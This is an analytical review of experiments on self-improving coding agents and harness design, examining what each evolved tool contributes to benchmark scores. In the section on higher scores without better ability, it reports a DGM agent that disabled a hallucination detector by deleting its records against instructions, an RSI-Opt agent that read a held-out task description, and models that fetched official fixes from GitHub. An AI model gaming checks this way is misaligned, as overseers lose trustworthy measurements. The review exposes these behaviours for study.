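| 4–8 | 38%, 30%, 37%, 33%, 27% | 33.0% |
| 9–15 | 47%, 46%, 44%, 44%, 27%, 53%, 51% | 44.6% |

(A score of 17% would be 8.5 out of 50 tasks, so some of these figures probably include repeated attempts or leave out some tasks.)

The overall improvement is real. The rise from 17% to 53% is about four standard errors, and the last seven versions average 27 points higher than the first four.

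The individual steps are much harder to interpret. Iteration 4 gained 16 points over iteration 3, but it only simplified the tests for one component, which is very unlikely to have helped the agent fix bugs in Django. The later versions stayed well above the first four, so the rise probably wasn't all luck. The diff-based editing added in iteration 3 may already have been helping, but that iteration scored low by chance.

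SICA's score rose from 27% at iteration 8 to 47% at iteration 9, which added the AST symbol locator. But SICA builds each new version on the earlier one with the highest utility, and utility comes to about 0.618 for iteration 6 and 0.613 for iteration 8. If iteration 9 was built on iteration 6, which scored 37%, it gained 10 points over the version it started from.

The rise from 27% at iteration 13 to 53% at iteration 14 is even more misleading. Iteration 14 was probably built on iteration 10 or 12, because each had an estimated utility of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for iteration 13. Iterations 10 and 12 scored 46% and 44%, so the new change, parsing only the relevant regions of a file, probably added 7 to 9 points.

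Even that gain may be chance. If the last seven versions all had a true score of 44.6%, the highest measured score among them would average about 54%. The low score at iteration 13 is harder to explain by chance, because it is 2.5 standard errors below the average. The change in that iteration shortened the context around diffs, which may have made the agent worse.

### The effect of SICA's time limit

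Under SICA's 300-second limit, an agent that edits faster can solve more tasks without getting better at finding the right fix.

Suppose an agent could eventually solve 60% of the tasks, and the times it needs for those tasks are spread evenly between 150 and 550 seconds. With a 300-second limit, it finishes 150/400 of those tasks and scores 22.5%. If a better editor saves 100 seconds on each task, it finishes 250/400 of them and scores 37.5%. The score rises by 15 points, although the agent would still solve 60% with unlimited time.

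A saving of that size is plausible, since overwriting a 1,000-line file takes about two minutes longer than replacing one passage.

Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the limit probably lowered the initial scores, especially on SWE-bench, and that much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper editing. They add that ordinary SWE-bench scores don't reflect speed and cost as much.

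Faster editing is useful in practice, but SICA's 36-point gain is weak evidence of how much it would help an agent with an hour for each task. Researchers could test this by rerunning the initial agent and the iteration 14 agent with a much longer time limit. If the gap mostly disappeared, speed would be the main explanation.

### Component tests in AHE

The most informative test of individual evolved components for coding comes from AHE, the system in which one agent revises another's harness. Lin and colleagues added each part of the finished harness to the initial one separately and tested each version on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.

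| Harness | All 89 tasks | Change | Hard tasks (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 69.7% | – | 51.7% |
| With long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
| With the new shell tool | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| With middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
| Complete | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

The memory consists of 12 lessons from earlier failures, such as leaving a margin when a task sets a performance target. The system prompt has 79 lines of general working rules.

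The three helpful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to repeated checks that the memory, middleware and prompt together cause. On hard tasks, the memory alone scored 10 points higher than the complete harness, a difference of three tasks.

The memory's overall lead over the initial harness is only about five tasks, and the scores of the four partial versions are all consistent with one attempt per task. With 89 tasks, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, so the parts could easily rank differently in another test. Lin and colleagues also don't report removing parts from the complete harness, which would show whether any part had become redundant.

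The paper concludes that written strategy transfers poorly, while tools, middleware and memory produce the improvement. Two other systems that started from the same harness and learned only from text or past attempts partly support this. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 74.6% and 74.2%, slightly below the initial harness at 75.2%, and used 29% and 11% more tokens. But the memory is also written text, and it was the best single addition, so the useful distinction may be between specific lessons and general advice.

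#### Predictions by the revising agent

AHE can also judge several changes made in the same round. For each change, the revising agent must list the tasks it expects the change to fix and those the change might break. The system compares these lists with the next results and can undo a change that didn't work.

The agent was fairly good at predicting successes. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, and these made up 51.4% of all the tasks that improved. Random guesses would have achieved 6.5% and 10.6%. The agent was much worse at predicting harm. Of the tasks it warned would get worse, only 11.8% did, and these made up 11.1% of all the tasks that got worse. Random guesses would have achieved about 5% on both measures.

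An agent's own account of a change is therefore likely to overstate the net benefit. This may be true of SICA's change list, which describes what each new tool was supposed to improve.

### HarnessFlow's gains on unseen tasks

*HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent makes 15 attempts to improve another agent's harness. Like DGM, it keeps every evaluated version and favors parents that score well or have few children. Two of its six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and BigCodeBench-Hard (a set of difficult programming problems), test coding. The other four cover customer service, everyday apps, shopping and web research.

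On SWE-bench, the best lineage added four features:

1. Retrieval of information from the repository's history.
2. A fix for differences between Python interpreters.
3. Retrieval of code by symbol.
4. A way to compact large patches before submission.

With GPT-5.4 mini, the score rose from 67.6% to 79.2% on the 100 tasks that guided the search. On 200 other tasks, the finished harness scored 75.4%, compared with 67.1% for the initial one. The gain shrank from 11.6 points to 8.3, much as DGM's did on Polyglot. The 8.3-point gain is more reliable because the system never used those 200 tasks to choose a harness.

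SICA also invented a symbol search, but this second case isn't quite the same kind of evidence, because the coding agent was changing another harness and could draw on a library of reusable parts. Hong and colleagues stress that the scores along the lineage are cumulative, so they don't show how much the symbol search contributed.

The ablations again test the search and its resources. Without the library of parts, the score on BigCodeBench-Hard fell from 32.5% to 31.9%, well within the variation between runs. Changing how the system chose parents had a far larger effect. On SWE-bench, the system scored 75.4% when it chose parents using a mixture of scores and number of children, 68.8% when it used only scores, and 68.3% when it used only the number of children.

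Hong and colleagues ran each finished harness five times, which shows how much one harness's score varies between runs but not how much results vary between searches. A second search with the same settings could produce a different harness with a quite different score. The same limitation applies to DGM's search ablations on SWE-bench.

### Tests of tool code and written procedures outside coding

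Two other experiments have useful designs, though they mostly concern work other than coding. *AT-AT* compares changing only a tool's description with changing both its description and its code. The table gives success rates on customer-service tasks.

| Domain | Original tools | New descriptions | New descriptions and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 52.2% | 51.3% | 59.2% |
| Retail | 77.0% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
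| Telecom | 29.5% | 31.2% | 36.8% |

Only the 7.3-point gain in telecom with new code is statistically significant. One successful change was a lookup that goes straight from a phone number to the right line on a customer's account, which no description could have added. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the optimiser that wrote only descriptions also received less information about past attempts in its prompt.

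The paper also estimates the most that better tools could help. A model reviewed 24 failures in each domain and judged which ones better tool code could have prevented. Preventable failures made up an estimated 8.9% of all attempts in telecom but only 3.1% in retail, where most failures were reasoning errors. The same method would work for DGM's patch check, which can help only on tasks where the model submits an empty or test-only patch.

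Gains were smaller in the coding part of the experiment. After changes to OpenCode's tools, success on unseen tasks rose from 49.3% to 51.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 75.6% to 77.2% on a lighter version. These percentages are consistent with ten attempts per task on 44 and 50 tasks respectively, which would mean nine more successes in 440 attempts and eight more in 500.

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) studied agents that adjust the training of neural networks, a very different task from fixing bugs in a repository. Over five generations, the system built up a playbook of written procedures and a library of code. Scores measure the improvement over a standard training recipe, in units of that recipe's run-to-run variation.

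| Agent | Three tasks used for evolution | Three unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 10.48 | 8.71 |
| Complete evolved version | 14.33 | 8.23 |
| Without the library | 14.45 | 8.00 |
| Without the playbook | 13.60 | 8.06 |

The complete version gained 3.85 on the tasks used for evolution, but removing either the library or the playbook hardly changed the result. The two probably contain much of the same knowledge, so either can replace the other. A test that removed both would show how much they contribute together.

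Frequent use doesn't prove that a component matters either. In the final tests, 82% of the evolved agents' training programs used a module from the library, yet the agent did just as well without it.

Evolution can also become too specialised. The score on the unseen tasks rose from 8.71 to 9.75 after the first generation, when most additions were general procedures. It then fell to 7.51 after the third and ended at 8.23, below its starting point, while the score on the evolution tasks kept rising. Lu and colleagues note that the later playbooks contained more recipes for the evolution tasks.

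### Higher scores without better ability

A change can also raise a score by interfering with the measurement, most clearly in DGM's side experiment on invented tool calls. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on three SWE-bench tasks and gave a maximum score of 2 for avoiding such calls.

One agent scored 1.67 with changes that did address the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two self-modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had disabled the detection by removing the records the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

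This invention had the largest score gain of the run, and someone had to read the code to discover that it wasn't the best one.

The hidden tests in the main coding runs are harder to evade because they run outside the agent's harness. AHE also prevents the revising agent from switching the model or raising its reasoning budget. Less obvious leaks are still possible. In RSI-Opt, one agent read the description of a task reserved for the final test, so Lu and colleagues excluded its version and a descendant from selection.

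### The inventions in order of evidence

The table ranks the inventions by the strength of the evidence that they raise the success rate, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement and doesn't reflect the size of each effect.

| Invention | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and viewing part of a file | SWE-agent's ablations, and early gains in both SICA and DGM | The Polyglot agent had it but gained little on SWE-bench |
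| Several attempts with a selector | Controlled tests with several models | Higher cost, and weak tests can pick the wrong patch |
| Rejecting empty and test-only patches | Came before DGM's score of 40.5%, and catches patches that can't pass | Nobody reports how often it rejects a patch |
| Locating symbols | SICA's scores on two benchmarks rose together, and controlled tests found small gains | SICA had a benchmark that rewarded it directly |
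| Written lessons and procedures | Best single addition in AHE | A lead of only five tasks, and general rules lowered the score |
| Running tests as a fixed step | A test-based selector needs it | Telling models to write tests made no clear difference |
| Summarising a long history | Helps when a task overflows the context window | Few ordinary bug fixes are that long |
| Choosing among edit methods, including diffs | Part of SICA's early gain | Later refinements had no visible effect on its editing score |

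Partial editing has the strongest support because SWE-agent's experiment tested it directly, with the model and tasks unchanged. SICA and DGM provide weaker support, but they started from different agents and both improved substantially after adding such editors. In more recent experiments, better editing tools have usually raised success rates by only a few percentage points.

There is good evidence that repeated attempts raise scores, but weaker evidence that they improve the agent, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare DGM's initial and final agents at equal cost.

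The patch check's contribution to the measured gains is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet submitted patches that didn't change the source code. Anyone with the logs of the initial agent's attempts could count these patches without rerunning it.

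## How the value of these tools depends on the model

Most of the gains from these inventions were measured on models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may need less help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, suggests why. Developers now reward models for finishing long coding tasks, so a model can learn what to try next, how to recover from a failed step and when to stop. Code that makes these decisions for it then becomes redundant. In the study, adding search trees, separate planners or several workers to a plain coding agent helped little and often hurt, and a stronger model in a basic harness tended to match a weaker model in a specialised one.

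The opposing view is that some functions can't move into the model. Training can teach a model to write a precise `sed` command, but the model still can't run the command, store a file or read more text than its context window holds.

Zhang and colleagues accept that better models have allowed simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks. But they argue that models can't absorb advanced tools, parallel workflows, external memory and some forms of checking, and that complex real-world tasks will need all of these.

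The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a function can stay outside the model without a dedicated tool. A shell, for example, already lets a model run tests, save notes and edit files. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a steep early gain from a few basic tools, then a plateau where more harness code mainly improves safety and convenience. It presents this as an intuition and does not measure where the plateau begins.

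### DGM's agents with other models

Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents with models that had not solved the tasks during the search.

| Benchmark | Model solving the tasks | Initial agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, as in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
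| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The paper concludes that the improvements carry over to other models. The SWE-bench results support this, although all three models attempted the tasks that had guided the search. The Polyglot results don't support it, because each Claude model solved only about three more exercises out of 225 (1.3 percentage points), and the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. The Claude models may still benefit modestly, but a gain as large as o3-mini's is very unlikely.

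Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than the older Claude model, the opposite of what the first position predicts. All three models scored within four points of one another on SWE-bench with the initial agent, but their scores ranged from 33.0% to 59.5% with the evolved agent. The initial harness seems to have prevented Claude 3.7 Sonnet from using its greater ability.

Several explanations could account for the uneven transfer, but Zhang and colleagues tested none of them:

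- The self-modifications responded to one model's failures, Claude's on SWE-bench and o3-mini's on Polyglot. If o3-mini often skipped testing and Claude didn't, a fixed test step would help only o3-mini. The logs of the initial agents could show whether this happened.
- Claude may have been used to the SWE-bench agent's editor, which closely resembles Anthropic's. But the Polyglot agent's editor resembles it even more closely, and Claude gained almost nothing there. The SWE-bench agent also doubled o3-mini's Polyglot score, so o3-mini could evidently benefit from tools that had evolved with Claude.
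- Claude's remaining Polyglot failures may have needed a different remedy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more exercises with the initial agent than o3-mini did with the evolved one, so the easier gains may already have been gone.

### Reasoning models inside a harness

On AIME and GPQA, o3-mini did better alone than inside SICA's initial agent, so the harness may have made the model worse. Robeyns and colleagues found that in many runs the main agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, merely passed the problem to a sub-agent that used o3-mini.

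Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added components interrupted o3-mini's reasoning, but this can't explain the whole shortfall, because the initial agent was already about seven points behind without them. They hope future work will train models jointly with the agent system.

A harness can also change how much a model gains from reasoning. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers, then ran the model twice on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, the small shell-only harness, but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. The model took more steps in the two larger harnesses when reasoning was off, which may have compensated for the loss, although the effect is uncertain with so few tasks.

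### Scores with only a shell

The SWE-bench website compares models using mini-SWE-agent because the agent has a simple loop and no special tools. Vals AI (2026) does the same on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because the scores are so high.

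Some models scored higher with the shell alone than in a commercial product. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in Factory's agent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. However, Codex cost about half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Code about a third as much.

These scores may partly reflect access to the answers. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. The table compares their later results with Vals AI's on the same 45 hard tasks. Both sets of results used mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI's counts are calculated from its percentages for each difficulty level.

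| Model | Vals AI | Liu and Han, web blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38 | 20 and 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 17 and 18 |

Chance can't explain such large gaps. Web access is a likely cause, but the two tests may also have had different limits on time and output. Vals AI used isolated cloud sandboxes but doesn't specify whether they blocked web access.

The case for a minimal harness still holds for at least one model despite this problem. With the web blocked, Claude Opus 5.5 using mini-SWE-agent solved 37 of the 45 hard tasks and 93.1% of a random sample of 391 others. Together, these results imply a score of about 92% on the whole benchmark.

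### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A shell-only score is also a useful baseline for a self-improvement run. HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score on the full set of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4% over 8,000 task attempts. Wang and colleagues report that the improved agent outscored the best human-designed agent using GPT-5 mini on the leaderboard.

HGM's final agent scores only slightly higher than mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, running the same model. Mini-SWE-agent scores 59.9% on the official leaderboard, according to Epoch AI, and 60.8% in Vals AI's test. HGM's final agent solved 41 more tasks than its initial agent, but switching from the initial agent to mini-SWE-agent would have gained about 34 to 38. HGM's score may also be slightly inflated because its search used the same tasks as the reported evaluation.

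The initial agent did worse than mini-SWE-agent even though both had a shell, and the reason is unclear. Their prompts and limits may have differed. The whole-file editor may also have hurt the initial agent by encouraging the model to overwrite files it would otherwise have edited through the shell.

Wang and colleagues then tested the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite. After they removed the tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified, 207 remained.

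| Agent and model | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Initial agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% |

The gain over the initial agent is about 11 tasks, and the lead over SWE-agent is one task in both comparisons. These results are decent evidence that the agent matches a good human design on new tasks. They are weaker evidence that its inventions help a stronger model, because Wang and colleagues give no score for the initial agent with GPT-5. Switching to GPT-5 raised the agent's score by 8.7 points, but the same switch raised mini-SWE-agent's score by 8.2 points in Vals AI's test, so the better model could explain the whole rise.

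### One model in several harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many runs without changing anything. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model altered 26%. Averaged over four models on the other tasks, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

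Results still depended on which harness was paired with which model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points.

A missing harness function probably explains part of the second gap. OpenCode limits the length of each response and doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the limit. This ended 34 attempts, of which 33 failed. Claude Code cut off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. A better model might write shorter responses, but it can't continue after the harness has stopped calling it.

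Adding Claude Code's request to OpenCode helped less than these figures suggest. Liu and Han reran 41 tasks that had failed in this way. The original OpenCode had an average pass rate of 58.5% on the rerun, so many of the earlier failures were evidently bad luck. With the added request, the average was 63.4%, a difference that could be chance.

Harness choice had a much larger effect in AutoLab, a benchmark in which agents spend 2 to 12 hours improving a working program. *Autolab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in three harnesses on 25 of the benchmark's tasks. Scores range from 0 for no improvement to 1, and a score of 0.5 on speed tasks matches a human-written reference solution. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a light harness called pi-mono and 0.64 in mini-SWE-agent. The best harness also depended on the model. GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 in pi-mono, where the other three models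 scored between 0.21 and 0.27, but it did no better in mini-SWE-agent than in Terminus 2, the benchmark's usual harness.

The models tended to submit too early in mini-SWE-agent, so Xu and colleagues gave it a new prompt with instructions to keep optimising and not to submit the first working version. Kimi K2.6 then cost $2.05 per attempt, compared with $0.40 in pi-mono. The prompt and the extra work it produced could account for much of the gain, so these results don't show that a shell is better than other tools. Persistence matters more in optimisation than in bug fixing, because an agent can almost always make a program a little faster.

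### Models trained with particular tools

The way developers train coding models helps explain why the pairing of model and harness matters. A model attempts tasks in some harness, and training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. Those actions use the names, parameters and formats of that harness's tools. According to *DCAS* (2026), almost every strong open model for this kind of work learned mainly from records of OpenHands, an open-source harness. Liu and Han cite the same paper's finding that models trained on one harness's records scored up to 29 points lower in another. The scores of models without this extra training varied much less.

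Training can make a tool unnecessary or hard to do without. A model with enough practice in the shell may not need a separate editor, while one trained with an editor may fail when it is missing. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four models either a shell alone or a shell with separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while keeping the working loop the same.

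| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | Shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Within the Nemotron family, the tools help less as the model gets larger, and they hurt the largest model. That model also cost 53% less to run on SWE-bench with only the shell, partly because it combined several operations in one command. The smallest model often called tools that it had learned in training but that the shell-only harness didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended this way.

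How much a model benefits from these tools depends on more than its general ability. With all the tools, Mistral Medium 3.5 did slightly better on SWE-bench than the largest Nemotron model, but its score fell 23 points when it had only the shell. It ended 32.8% of its shell-only attempts without editing a file, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools. On Terminal-Bench, where it did most of its work through the shell anyway, removing the other tools didn't lower its score.

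The editing tools also required the model to read a file before changing it and checked Python code after each edit, so some of their benefit in the comparison may come from these checks.

### Features in current products

Claude Code and OpenCode include several of the features that SICA and DGM invented, while mini-SWE-agent leaves most of them to the shell.

| Feature | Claude Code and OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Models without the feature |
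|---|---|---|---|
| Editing, viewing and searching parts of files | Separate tools | Shell commands | Strong models often do as well, but some others fail |
| Summarising a long history | Automatic | None | An attempt ends when the context window is full |
| A planning procedure | A separate phase | None | Strong models do about as well but may cost more |

The strongest models no longer need a separate tool for partial editing, the invention with the best evidence behind it. Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code and had Claude Opus 5 attempt the 45 hard tasks. It solved 36 and 37 in two runs without the tools, and 36, 35 and 35 in three runs with them. The model still needed to edit parts of files, but it could do this through the shell. With only 45 tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the tools.

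Models also depend less on history management when they have larger context windows. Fan and colleagues compared four ways of shortening the history against a harness that stopped when the window was full. Shortening the history raised SWE-bench scores by an average of 35.7 points across their models with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the benefit came from preventing attempts from ending early. A product still needs history management for work that outgrows even a large window. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.8-27B overran its window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in one run, although the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too.

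The effect of planning depended on the model's ability. A stored task list raised the smallest Nemotron model's SWE-bench score from 13.6% to 25.2%. It lowered the scores of the largest Nemotron model and Mistral Medium 3.5 by 2.0 and 0.4 points respectively, but cut their costs by about 30%, mainly because the models did less checking after editing the code.
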